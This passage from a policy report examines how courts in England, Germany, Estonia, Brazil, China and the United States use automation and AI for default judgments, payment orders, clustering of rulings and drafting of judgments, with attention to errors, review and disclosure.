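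The formula changed the customer's legal position by fixing her monthly payments, but she had already admitted the debt, and anyone could repeat the calculation. The timing of objections is less satisfactory. The court asked the decorator before judgment whether he accepted the £45, and a judge had to set the rate if he refused, but the customer could object only after judgment.

Extending the staff rules to more ambitious software would require legislation, because section 67B refers to "persons" whom the courts employ. Parts of the scheme would also work well for software. The head of the judiciary could approve a system for one listed task, attach conditions, and withdraw the approval if the system performed badly. A list of forbidden functions would be as easy to write for software as for staff. Authorisation would need more care than it does for a legal adviser, because a supplier may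 replace the model inside an approved product several times within months. Each significant update would therefore need fresh approval.

Independence is harder to reproduce in a program. A minister cannot tell a legal adviser to be stricter about late defences, but somebody has to choose how strict a program will be, and that choice applies to every case. If the department that runs the courts writes the specification, it gives the kind of direction that the 2018 Act forbids, even if it never mentions a particular case. Judges would have to control those settings themselves, with technical staff who answer to them.

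Reconsideration was also designed for decisions made at human speed. If parties challenged 2% of decisions, a district judge would receive two a week from a legal adviser who made 100, but 400 from a program that made 20,000. A program that misapplies a rule also gets every similar case wrong, while a legal adviser's misreading affects only her own cases. Reconsideration on request corrects only the cases in which somebody complains. A court that used the staff rules as its model would therefore have to add a safeguard, such as having judges check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

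With that addition, the English rules are a reasonable model for tasks such as cancelling a judgment that was entered after a defence had arrived. They are much less suitable for default judgments themselves, because a right to reconsideration gives little protection to a defendant who has not read any of her post.

### Germany's two chances to object

Germany's payment-order procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, is more explicit that the court has not assessed the claim. A creditor who says he is owed a fixed sum applies to a court that handles these orders in bulk. The Code of Civil Procedure expressly permits processing by machine, in which case the court should deal with applications by the next working day. The court checks that the application is complete and suitable for the procedure. It does not examine whether the debt exists, and it must tell the debtor this in the order.

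The debtor has two weeks to object to the payment order and does not need to give reasons. If she objects, the order cannot be enforced, and either side can ask for the dispute to go to an ordinary court. There the creditor has to set out his claim, and prove it if she contests it. The court will accept a late objection if it has not yet taken the next step.

That step is an enforcement order, which the creditor has to request separately. If the creditor does not request it within six months of the first order reaching the debtor, the first order lapses. The enforcement order has the same effect as a default judgment, and the creditor can begin enforcement straight away. But the debtor has another two weeks to object, again without having to give reasons, and an objection at this stage automatically sends the case to a judge.

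For someone who notices the problem late, this is a better second chance than the English one, because the German debtor only has to object in time, while the English driver has to show a real prospect of success and explain her delay. Once the second period has ended, the English rules are more lenient. To reopen the case, a German debtor must then usually show that she missed the deadline through no fault of her own. English courts have no fixed cut-off, although they become less sympathetic as the months pass.

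The German procedure gives a defendant two chances to object, but both depend on her opening a letter. If she has moved abroad or is too ill to deal with her post, the second chance gives her little extra protection.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

Many accounts of AI in courts mention Estonia, usually because of a story that its government has denied. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019), repeating a report in Wired magazine, said that the justice ministry had officially asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. The Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and said there had never been "that kind of project or even an ambition" in the Estonian public sector. *Robot judge*, a later summary by the law firm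 Ellex, also reports that no AI judges are in use in Estonia.

The ministry did plan to automate the country's payment-order procedure, which a single department of one courthouse handles. According to its 2022 account, court officials ran the procedure with software that tracked deadlines and generated and sent every document, with no signature needed. Officials still checked some details by hand, such as debtors' addresses. Elsewhere in the courts, the ministry had two machine-learning projects under way, one to transcribe hearings and the other to remove names from published rulings. It did not rule out using AI to assist judges in future.

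The payment-order plan covers many people, though it sounds less dramatic than a robot judge. The ministry put payment orders at about half of all civil cases. The law firm NJORD Law cites the courts' yearbook for 2020, which counted 45,566 payment-order cases and 33,658 other civil matters. A robot judge would have had to weigh evidence in disputed claims, and people would probably have watched it closely. Fully automating payment orders does not require weighing evidence, since the officials who now run the procedure do not decide who is right either.

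The four questions from the previous section separate these procedures as follows.

| Procedure | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English default judgment on request | Yes | No | Without a response, the claimant's request leads to judgment | Staff check the record; no judge looks unless someone applies |
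| Online repayment formula | Yes, it sets the monthly rate | No, it applies a formula | The calculated rate stands after 19 days | Only if a party objects |
| Legal adviser cancelling a wrongly entered judgment | Yes | A little, mostly dates and documents | The judgment stays in place | Yes, the adviser decides from the file |
| German payment and enforcement orders | Yes, once enforceable | No | Silence lets the creditor obtain an enforceable order | No judge looks unless the debtor objects |

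Weighing evidence cannot be the only test of whether a system decides cases. The procedures in the first and last rows don't require anyone to weigh evidence, yet both can end with bailiffs taking someone's property.

### What a defendant's silence shows

The case for these procedures is that the defendant can stop them with one form, after which the claimant has to prove the claim. The defendant knows better than any court clerk whether she owes the money. If she does owe it, a judge's review would only cause delay and take time from other cases. On this view, her silence is reasonable evidence that there is no dispute, and the rare mistake can be corrected afterwards.

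The argument works for a defendant who received the papers, understood them and chose to do nothing. But David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, says that people in American courts may also fail to respond because they are short of time or money, have no access to a lawyer, find the process confusing or have difficulty finding help online (*Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*, Stanford HAI's 2025 report of a seminar he gave). About 75% of the 20 million civil cases filed in the United States each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, and the default judgments that result can be unjust.

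Engstrom's list is an expert's diagnosis of a different court system, and it does not show what share of silent defendants had a defence. Finding out would require taking a random sample of default judgments, tracing the defendants and examining the debts. Without such a study, a low objection rate is ambiguous, much like a low override rate. It could mean that most claims are sound, or that most people with a defence never send it in.

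There has been some concern in Parliament about whether defendants hear about the claim at all. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government would consider requiring tracked delivery for notices of impending County Court judgments. Sackman answered that service is a matter for the committee that writes the procedural rules. In July 2025 the committee consulted on changes that include serving claims electronically where there had already been electronic contact with the defendant before the claim. Email would reach some people who have moved house, but recipients could mistake a message about an unpaid parking charge for a scam.

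The one-form defence is strongest in Germany, where a debtor can object twice without giving a reason, and weaker in England, where a debtor has to make a case after judgment. It does not help debtors in either country who never knew about the claim. Courts could help them by checking undefended claims more closely, and software might make that affordable. Engstrom's team and the Los Angeles Superior Court have been developing a tool that checks default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them. It could catch up to 10% of problematic judgments, which Stanford HAI calls a major improvement over manual review. If that is right, current checks catch very few problematic judgments, and most would still get through with the tool.

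A similar tool in England would have less information to use. It could compare addresses and dates, but on many Money Claim Online files the only account of the debt is the claimant's description, which is limited to 1,080 characters.

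## Brazil and Shenzhen: processing similar cases in batches

A court that receives thousands of nearly identical claims can save time by handling them together. In Ceará, a state in north-eastern Brazil, clerks use software to group similar rulings, then prepare the follow-up paperwork for a whole group at once. In the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen, judges use a language model to draft the judgments themselves. They still decide one case at a time, so this is not strictly batch processing, but the same model supplies the reasoning for many cases.

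### What happens after a ruling in Ceará

Brazil's state courts closed more than 30 million cases in 2025 but still ended the year with nearly 58 million pending, according to *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB). The state of Ceará received 692,630 new cases that year and finished it with more than a million pending. According to the IDB, Brazilian judges already had nearly 7,000 cases each on average in 2019, and nearly three-quarters of Ceará's cases remained unresolved. In 2021, Ceará's judiciary began a modernisation programme with the bank's support, which produced MIDAS, its software for grouping rulings.

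Most rulings create work for clerks. If a judge orders a summons, a clerk writes the letter that tells the defendant about the claim. If she orders an attachment, which ties up a debtor's property so that it can go towards the debt, a clerk prepares that order. In Fortaleza, the state capital, a central office does this work for 104 court units. Without MIDAS, a clerk handles rulings one at a time, opening each one, working out what it requires, picking a template, filling in the parties' details and registering the document.

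MIDAS converts the text of every waiting ruling into a form that a computer can compare, then groups similar texts into clusters that nobody has defined in advance. If ten rulings each order a summons in a debt case, MIDAS puts them in one cluster because their wording is almost the same apart from the names, addresses and amounts. The clerk analyses the cluster once and generates the ten letters together, filling in only the details that vary.

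### A trial with 62 clerks

The court tested MIDAS from 30 June to 14 August 2025. Of the 62 clerks in the test, 37 had the software, although 22 of those also did some work the old way. The other 25 formed the control group. The clerks produced 43,614 documents in total, which the study calls "case files" although each is a single letter or order. Clerks with MIDAS produced about ten more documents a day than the control group, a difference of 37.6%.

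The result is barely statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), but it does not depend on a few extraordinary days. When Pierri and colleagues excluded days with more than 100 documents (24 in the MIDAS group and two in the control group), the estimate fell only slightly, to about eight documents.

The paper assumes that a control-group clerk produces 30 documents in an eight-hour day, so the gain cuts the time per document from 16 minutes to 12. But its percentage gain implies a control average of about 26 documents a day, which would mean a fall from roughly 18 minutes to 13. Either way, a clerk saves four or five minutes on each document.

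It is less clear how much of this the software caused, because the court did not assign clerks to the two groups at random. Pierri and colleagues report that nobody followed a systematic rule in choosing them, but the MIDAS group could still have been faster to begin with. Although the statistical model allows for variation between clerks, it does not show whether the faster ones happened to end up in the same group. Records of each clerk's output before the trial would have helped to check this.

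To randomise the trial, a script shuffled each cluster of rulings and diverted some to the control group, so both groups should have drawn on the same pool. But the control group handled 5,799 of the 6,479 urgent documents, because urgent rulings could not wait for a cluster to form. Even among the non-urgent documents, 16.3% in the MIDAS group came from final judgments, compared with 7.3% in the control group. Random assignment would be very unlikely to produce a gap that large among 37,000 documents. The estimate remains about ten extra documents a day after adjusting for the mix of work, which is somewhat reassuring.

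Pierri and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because many clerks in the MIDAS group used the tool only part of the time. That would be correct if the two groups were otherwise equal. The tool plausibly saves time by removing repeated steps, but the actual saving could be larger or smaller than estimated.

Parties may care more about how long they wait. For non-urgent rulings, the median time before the clerk produced the document was six days in the MIDAS group and two days in the control group. The study does not explain the difference, but a ruling that arrives early has to wait for similar ones to form a cluster. A clerk can therefore become more productive while an individual defendant's letter goes out later.

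The trial did not measure errors in the documents, changes in the backlog or the outcomes of cases. If clerks finish their part sooner, the queue may just move to the judges. The evaluation also had ties to the project, since the IDB co-financed the modernisation programme and one of the three authors works as a clerk at the court.

The court is nevertheless expanding its use of AI. A September 2025 presentation by the state's Court of Justice (TJCE, 2025) listed MIDAS among the tools already available to its units. According to Pierri and colleagues, the next trial will cover the whole state, be properly randomised, and add a tool that helps judges draft decisions.

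### One ruling in the wrong group

Pierri and colleagues argue that a mistake by MIDAS cannot directly affect the parties' rights, because the judge has already ruled and the clerk controls what goes out. In their view, a bad cluster reduces efficiency somewhat. They add that the clerk examines each case as carefully as before and merely avoids repeating the same steps nine times.

Repeating the task for each case also gave clerks a chance to notice when one was different. Suppose nine of ten rulings order a summons, while the tenth tells the creditor to find the defendant's new address first. Most of the standard wording is identical, so the tenth joins the cluster, and the clerk generates ten summonses. One goes to a flat that the defendant left a year ago. According to the study, a summons gives a party legal knowledge of the case and starts the deadlines. She could miss her chance to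 defend the claim, much like the English driver whose claim form went to her old address. If the documents were attachment orders, the mistake could freeze someone's property.

The study reports no such case, and clerks who work through rulings one at a time also send wrong letters. Nobody has measured whether MIDAS makes wrong letters more or less common. A court could find out with little work by comparing a random sample of letters with the rulings they are based on.

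### Brazil's risk classes

The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, sets the rules for tools like these. Its *Resolução Nº 615* (2025) replaced a 2020 resolution that predated the spread of generative AI. The new resolution took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts a year to make existing systems comply.

The resolution bans outright any system whose results humans cannot review or change. Courts also may not use software to rank people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. The same ban covers tools that profile people to predict crime or to support rulings in employment cases, and tools that read emotions from biometric data.

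Using AI to assess evidence in a contested case is high-risk, as is using it to reach a conclusion about how the law applies to particular facts, including the amount of damages. The software that valued the carpenter's shelves at £1,350 in the café dispute would be in this category. A court can still use a high-risk system, but it must register the project before development starts, assess its effect on fundamental rights, publish the conclusions and submit the system to regular audits.

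The resolution treats grouping documents and cases as low-risk as long as a responsible person supervises it, and this description closely fits MIDAS. But the resolution does not specify what supervising a batch involves, so a clerk could claim to have supervised ten rulings after reading only one or skimming all ten.

A national committee can move a system to a higher class. The grounds include harm that is hard to reverse, especially to procedural rights, and significant steps in a case that are taken automatically. When courts identify an incident that harms their services, they must report it within 72 hours, and a series of mistaken summonses should count as such an incident.

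The CNJ classes drafting text for a ruling as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. The task becomes high-risk if the software works out the answer itself. Tasks that only prepare for high-risk work are also classed as low-risk. A summary of the evidence might fall into this group, even though it can influence the result by leaving out a receipt.

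Generative AI is not allowed to decide a case autonomously, and the judge remains fully responsible for the ruling. The judge can choose whether to mention in the ruling that AI helped write it. The court's internal system must log this help automatically, so the court has a record of it even if the parties don't know.

### How a judge in Shenzhen produces a judgment

Shenzhen's system covers far more of a case than MIDAS does. The city's Intermediate People's Court built it in 2024 around language models specialised for law. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that, according to the court, the system now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal litigation, from filing and review to hearings and document preparation. It also finds similar cases and generates the reasoning for judgments, according to Newsgd, a regional news site.

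*How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) gives an independent account of the drafting. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment. In a loan dispute, for example, the judge might decide that the borrower owes the principal but not the late fees. The model would then draft reasons for that decision, and the judge would correct them. Liu and Li expect judges to keep deciding first even as the technology improves, because judges, not machines, are accountable for the result.

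This kind of drafting would probably count as low-risk under Brazil's rules. The judge decides the outcome before she sees a draft, so she is less exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer because the machine is usually right.

Liu and Li worry that the model will make a judge more confident in a mistaken first view. Writing out the reasons for a decision tests it. A judge who tries to explain why late fees are not due may discover while writing that the contract allows them. If she gives the model her conclusion and has it write the reasons, it can produce a fluent explanation anyway, and she loses that chance to catch her mistake. The evidence for this effect is thin so far, since their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

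Software may also shape her first view. State broadcaster CGTN (2025) described a similar system in Kunshan, in the eastern province of Jiangsu. In a dispute involving a property management company, the system sorted the papers, summarised the case and highlighted the main legal questions, including whether the company had met its duty to keep people safe. After the hearing, Judge Zhao Yating used the system to generate more than 70% of the draft judgment. Zhao decided the case after hearing it, but the software had already framed the issues. If it had missed one, and neither party had a lawyer to raise it, that issue might not have come up at the hearing either.

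### The formal limit in China and the court's figures

China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, stated in a December 2022 opinion that AI may assist with a trial but may not decide in a judge's place. The court's president, Zhang Jun, reaffirmed AI's assisting role before the national legislature in March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026). Liu Guixiang, a judge on the court, had taken the same position in September 2025 and warned about bias, opacity and leaks of private data, as Yoo (2025) reported in *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*.

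Shenzhen's court has adopted the principle too, as the first of four in its guidelines on AI agents, which are programs that can carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The court issued the guidelines with Tsinghua University's Institute for Internet Justice and SRIBD, a research institute in Shenzhen.

A rule like this makes the judge answerable for the judgment but doesn't specify how much work she has to do before signing it. Brazil's resolution at least requires courts to train staff before they use generative AI that the court has bought. In China, training is neither mandatory nor systematic, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas*, though its entry on China covers criminal justice.

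Shared terms can hide such differences. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and argue that terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" create an illusion of agreement among these courts. "Assistance" needs the same caution, since it can mean filling in the address on a summons or drafting the reasons for a judgment.

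Zheng, citing a social media post by the court, reports that Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average. If a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year, that leaves about two hours and 40 minutes per case, down from roughly four hours in 2024. Many cases are simple, and a judge who no longer types standard paragraphs may have more time to think about the difficult ones.

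But these are the court's own figures, and they count cases without measuring how well the judges decided them. They also lack a comparison group of Shenzhen judges who worked without the system, so changes in case types or staffing could explain part of the increase. To learn whether the quality of judgments was maintained, an outside researcher would need to know how often higher courts reversed them and how much of each draft the judges rewrote.

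Some lawyers are unconvinced. One, surnamed Ren, told Newsgd that AI-assisted trials lacked accountability and might produce overly mechanical decisions. Zhao Juhua, the president of the Shenzhen court, replied in effect that the system supports human judgment rather than replacing it. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) also carried this account.

The court says that dozens more cities will now introduce the system. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) raises the concern that, without uniform national standards, it could increase inequalities between regions. The Supreme People's Court launched its own legal language model in November 2024, which Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, considers a significant step towards comprehensive use of AI in the legal system. Greater uniformity would also carry a risk, because the more courts rely on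 one model, the further any mistake in it can spread.

### How an error spreads through a batch

Suppose a clerk prepares 200 documents one at a time and gets 1% of them wrong. On average, two people receive a wrong document. If the clerk instead prepares all 200 as a batch, with a 1% chance of choosing the wrong template, the average is still two. But on average, one batch in 100 gives all 200 people the wrong document, and the other 99 contain no errors.

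An error repeated across a batch is easier to discover than an error in a single case. If each affected person has a 5% chance of complaining, a single wrong letter will usually go unnoticed. If 200 people receive wrong letters and act independently, the chance that at least one complains is above 99.9%. That complaint helps the other 199 only if the court kept a list of the cases in the batch and checks them without waiting for those people to apply.

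The single ruling that was put in the wrong cluster is harder to catch, because the nine summonses sent with it were correct and there is no pattern of complaints.

A language model can repeat an error even when cases are not processed in batches. If Shenzhen's model got a rule about late fees wrong, it might put the same faulty paragraph into judgments by dozens of judges over several months. Each judge would see the paragraph only in her own cases, where it might look reasonable. An automatic log like the one Brazil requires would show which judgments to check once somebody had noticed the problem.

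### When two cases are alike

MIDAS compares rulings that judges have already made. The wording of a ruling largely determines what the clerk has to do next, so it makes sense to prepare the same document for similarly worded rulings.

The wording of a claim is much weaker evidence that two cases are alike, because companies that sue in bulk use the same template for everyone. Nearly all of the English parking company's claims would fall into one cluster, including one against a driver who had already paid and another against someone who had sold the car a month earlier. The differences would appear in any defences and evidence the defendants sent.

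If a court went further than Ceará or Shenzhen and had a judge decide 200 loan claims together using one draft, the judge would be finding that no borrower had a relevant fact that the others lacked. Identifying the relevant facts requires knowledge of the law. A borrower's street name does not affect whether she owes the money, but the date of her last payment may determine whether the lender sued too late. Treating the 200 cases as alike is therefore part of deciding each one, even if it appears in the software as a sorting step.

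| Process | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS in Ceará | Yes, once the document goes out | Hardly; it compares the wording of rulings | The ruling waits for a clerk | The clerk analyses the cluster once, not each ruling |
| Drafting in Shenzhen | Once the judge issues the judgment | Yes, it writes reasons for the judge's result | The case waits for the judge | Yes, the judge decides before the draft, though software may have summarised the file |
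| 200 judgments from one draft (hypothetical) | Once the judge issues them | Yes, including the finding that the cases are alike | The cases wait for the judge | Only in the cases she opens |

There is a good argument for deciding some questions together. Two hundred borrowers who signed the same contract should have its late-fee clause interpreted the same way, but twenty judges working separately might interpret it differently. A court could interpret the clause once and then consider whether each borrower had paid, had really signed, or had some other defence. That second stage takes most of the judge's time, so a court with a backlog has reason to shorten it. Borrowers who do not respond are also worst off at this stage, because the lender's template makes their cases look more alike than they may be.

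## United States: AI-drafted rulings and who answers for them

CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported that the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing software called Learned Hand in February 2026. The software reads the parties' papers and drafts a ruling, and the judge then decides whether to adopt it. In Shenzhen, by contrast, a judge decides the case before having a model write the reasons.

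### From a motion to a draft ruling

About half a dozen civil judges have access to the software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*. The contract costs roughly $314,000 and runs into early 2027. Shlomo Klapper, who founded the company in 2024 after clerking for a federal appeals judge, says courts in ten states use the product. He remembers cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five spare hours to read the papers.

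The pilot concentrates on motions, which are requests for a ruling on some part of a case before trial. They include motions to approve the settlement of a class action and motions for summary judgment, in which a party asks the judge to decide a claim without a trial because there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. These motions suit software because they are long and repetitive, but a ruling on one can end a case.

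Suppose a bakery sues its landlord after a burst pipe floods the basement and ruins $90,000 of equipment. Under the lease, the landlord is liable only if he knew about the faulty pipe. He asks for summary judgment, arguing that the bakery has no evidence he knew, and the bakery's lawyer responds with 300 pages of exhibits. The software summarises both sides' papers and drafts a tentative ruling, using samples of the judge's earlier writing to imitate her style. California civil judges commonly issue tentative rulings before a hearing so that the parties can see which way the judge is leaning and argue about it while she can still change her mind.

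The court requires judges in the pilot to review and edit the draft before they adopt it. The software also has a feature called "Deep Verify", which checks every sentence of the draft against the cited sources and gives the judge links to them. Klapper says judges therefore don't have to take the company's word for anything.

This check should catch most invented cases, but, like the citations in Lancaster County's tool, it helps less with what the software overlooked. Suppose page 212 of the bakery's exhibits is an email in which the building manager promises to fix the pipe. The draft overlooks the email and states that the bakery has no evidence that the landlord knew about the problem. That statement has no page to link to, so the judge could click on every link in the draft, find that each one supports the sentence beside it, and still deny the bakery a trial it should have had.

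If the AI imitates a judge's style, she may also be less likely to check its draft. When she reads a clerk's draft, she can usually tell that someone else wrote it, which is a small reminder to check it.

### Testing on motions that judges have already decided

The court has given two different accounts of the pilot. Its rule about editing drafts before adopting them only makes sense if the drafts concern undecided motions. But a spokesperson later told CalMatters that the court tests the software on motions judges have already decided, and is "several months, if not years" away from implementing such a tool. The contract allows testing on live cases. Riverside County's court has a $10,000 agreement with the company, and its attorneys mainly use the software to draft research memos for judges. Neither court would say whether the people suing there know that the court is testing the tool on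 their cases.

It is sensible to test the software first on motions that judges have already decided. If a judge refused the landlord's motion last year because of the email, and the software would have granted it, the court learns about a weakness in the software and the bakery still gets its trial. The court has to examine each disagreement, since the judge may have been wrong.

The test's larger limitation is that it measures the quality of the draft but not its effect on the judge, who had made up her mind before the software ran. To measure that effect, the court would have to give drafts on new motions to some judges and withhold them from others.

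By May 2026, the company had published no results from its own tests for accuracy and bias. Officials would not describe in detail how they would decide whether the tool could safely expand to criminal and family cases, although the Los Angeles contract includes a plan to test it in the criminal, family and probate divisions. The criminal motions it allows include motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction.

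In March, two judges who lead the court's criminal branch told colleagues that the tool could one day assist with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which allows people to challenge convictions or sentences affected by racial bias. One judge who was there said the software could generate tentative decisions on whether a petition should go further. Klapper and the court's chief executive, David Slayton, denied any such plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the contract permits this use but said it had "not commenced in any way".

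Since the summer of 2025, Michigan's highest court has used the Learned Hand software to review applications for permission to appeal, a form of triage. Courts often refuse such applications in a sentence or two, so applicants have very little text in which to find a mistake.

### How far the software resembles a law clerk

The Los Angeles court defends the pilot by comparing the software to its human staff. Its chief spokesman, Rob Oftring Jr., told the Los Angeles Times that research attorneys and law clerks have long summarised papers, researched the law and drafted rulings, and that this help "does not supplant the judicial officer's independent role in decision-making". The comparison is reasonable up to a point. Judges routinely sign orders that somebody else drafted and are responsible for the whole ruling, and the parties don't find out which paragraphs the clerk wrote.

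Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objects that a suggested result "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot, speaking anonymously, said that even a draft the judge rejects becomes a psychological reference point. This effect is called anchoring, and researchers have tested it in experiments on judges.

However, Hochman was talking about human assistants when he described this influence. If he is right, courts have had the problem since clerks began writing drafts, and the remedy is for judges to read the file first, whoever does the drafting. Software could still make the problem worse. A clerk has time to draft rulings on only some of the motions on a busy calendar, so the judge has to work through the others from scratch. With Learned Hand, every motion could come with a draft.

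The comparison is weaker for the choice of assistant. A judge who works with the same clerk for a year learns, for example, that he is excellent on contracts but careless about deadlines, and she checks his drafts accordingly. The judges got the software through a court contract, and it combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If one of those companies changes its model, the software may start making different kinds of mistakes without any judge noticing.

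The judge, unlike the parties, can question the clerk or the software about a draft. If she asks her clerk why his draft ignores the building manager's email, he might admit that he never got to page 212, or he might explain that the manager had no authority to speak for the landlord. In the first case she needs to go back to the exhibits, and in the second she has a legal point to consider. Software will also generate an explanation, but only when she asks for one, and it may have little to do with how the draft was produced.

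Klapper argues that machines have an advantage here because courts can test them for bias in a way they cannot test people. A court could, for example, run the bakery's motion through the software a thousand times, changing only the owner's name, and count how often the result changed. But the advantage is theoretical for everyone outside the company until somebody publishes the results of such tests.

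For a backlog, the most important difference between a clerk and an AI assistant is how many judges rely on each. A clerk who misunderstands leases affects the cases of one judge, or perhaps a few. If Learned Hand's drafts were slightly too quick to find that a tenant had no evidence, the same bias could affect rulings in ten states. Judges who thought they had reached the same conclusion independently would partly be following the same software. And if a state's trial and appeal courts both relied on it, an appeal would be less independent than it appeared.

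### What the parties find out

Los Angeles judges do not have to tell the parties that they used the tool. Slayton told the Los Angeles Times that state rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but that no rule requires them to disclose it. Court policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when generative AI wrote the entire document, according to CalMatters.

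The requirement to disclose rulings written entirely by AI covers almost nothing in the pilot, because a judge who follows the editing rule never issues such a ruling. Only a judge who broke that rule would have anything to disclose, and disclosing it would mean admitting the violation.

There are reasonable arguments against a broader duty to disclose. Judges don't disclose what their clerks wrote. A notice that "AI assisted with this ruling" would cover both a judge who had software tidy up her citations and one who adopted twenty pages unread, and it would give every losing party something to attack. Judges also seem reluctant to discuss the subject. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026), a report from a conference at Stanford, describes a survey of 135 judges in San Diego County. The response rate was 10 to 12%, and most of them were unwilling to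 talk about their use of AI. At the same conference, the law professor Harry Surden said that over 60% of federal judges had used AI at least once at work.

The trial judge in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI as an "adjunct" to his work on a case about Texas election law. When the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled on the appeal in February 2026, its judges wrote that it was uncertain whether he had meant the case in front of them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). If a judge doesn't disclose whether AI contributed to a ruling and the appeal judges can't tell, the parties probably can't either. People who agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, by contrast, know that AI is involved.

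Disclosure would be most useful when the tentative ruling comes out, because the parties can still respond to it. If the bakery's lawyer knew that software had written the first draft, she would check whether it had dealt with all her exhibits. She has good reason to check anyway, because California's appeal courts can refuse to hear a complaint about a defect in a tentative decision if the party did not raise it at the time. The parties are therefore partly responsible for catching the software's errors, even if they don't know that the judge used it.

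An internal log like the one Brazil requires would be a compromise, and it would have given the Fifth Circuit somewhere to look.

### Two faulty federal orders in 2025

Two federal judges issued AI-assisted orders in the summer of 2025 that nobody had checked properly. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued the first on 30 June, an opinion in a securities case against CorMedix. On 22 July, the defendants' lawyers sent the court a list of errors, which Grassley (2025) later summarised in a letter to the judge. The opinion credited the defendants with statements they said they had never made, attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Neals later withdrew the opinion.

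On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued an emergency order pausing a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. The state attorney general's office complained that the order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and referred to four people unconnected to the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

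The judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, wrote to them. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of his chambers and the law school. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the docket. Wingate (2025) wrote that his drafts normally go through several levels of review, but an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake.

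One judge had a ban and the other had a review process, but neither stopped the faulty order. Neals has since put his ban in writing and added several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff must print every cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases is probably the most useful of these measures, because staff will be unable to find a made-up case to print, even if nobody admits to having used AI.

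The parties in Mississippi waited a long time for an official explanation. In an order on 1 August, Wingate described the mistakes as "clerical". He later explained that he had meant failures to confirm certain information, not errors in his core legal reasoning. In early October, Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* (2025) still reported only that the errors "may have involved" generative AI. The judge's letter mentioning Perplexity is dated 21 October, three months after the faulty order.

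Wingate also removed the faulty order from public view. Grassley wanted him to put it back to complete the record. Wingate declined because people, particularly litigants without lawyers, might cite it by mistake. The court is keeping a copy, and another is an exhibit to a motion. His concern is fair, but printing "withdrawn" across the top of each page would have dealt with it.

Nobody knows how often this happens. The office that administers the federal courts told Grassley that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). The office's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they verify everything AI produces and suggests that they consider disclosing its use. The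 blog advises losing parties to check any ruling for invented citations, since that costs less than an appeal.

Corporate defendants and a state attorney general's office found these errors. They were unusually well placed to do so because their lawyers read every line of an order. A tenant without a lawyer would probably assume that the cases cited in a judge's ruling exist.

### The judge who signed an order citing fake cases

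In March 2026, the California Court of Appeal considered a trial court's duty to check citations in a case that news reports call *Campos v. Munoz*. Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's lawyer, a cousin working for free, opposed the request by citing a nonexistent California Supreme Court ruling, *Marriage of Twigg*, which Munoz had found in a Reddit article about pet custody.

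A court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge, heard both of them and ruled against Torres. She then told his lawyer to write up the order, as California judges often do. The lawyer's draft cited *Twigg* and another fake case, and the commissioner signed it. Munoz's side had supplied both cases, and neither lawyer had looked them up. On appeal, Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was "legitimate" and gave further invented details. She later conceded that some of the false information may have come from AI tools.

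The appeal judges had "no difficulty" concluding that a court abuses its discretion if it relies in material part on fictional cases, according to the opinion reproduced in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*. But they held that Torres had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer wrote the order and never objected to the citations. They upheld the order and fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000.

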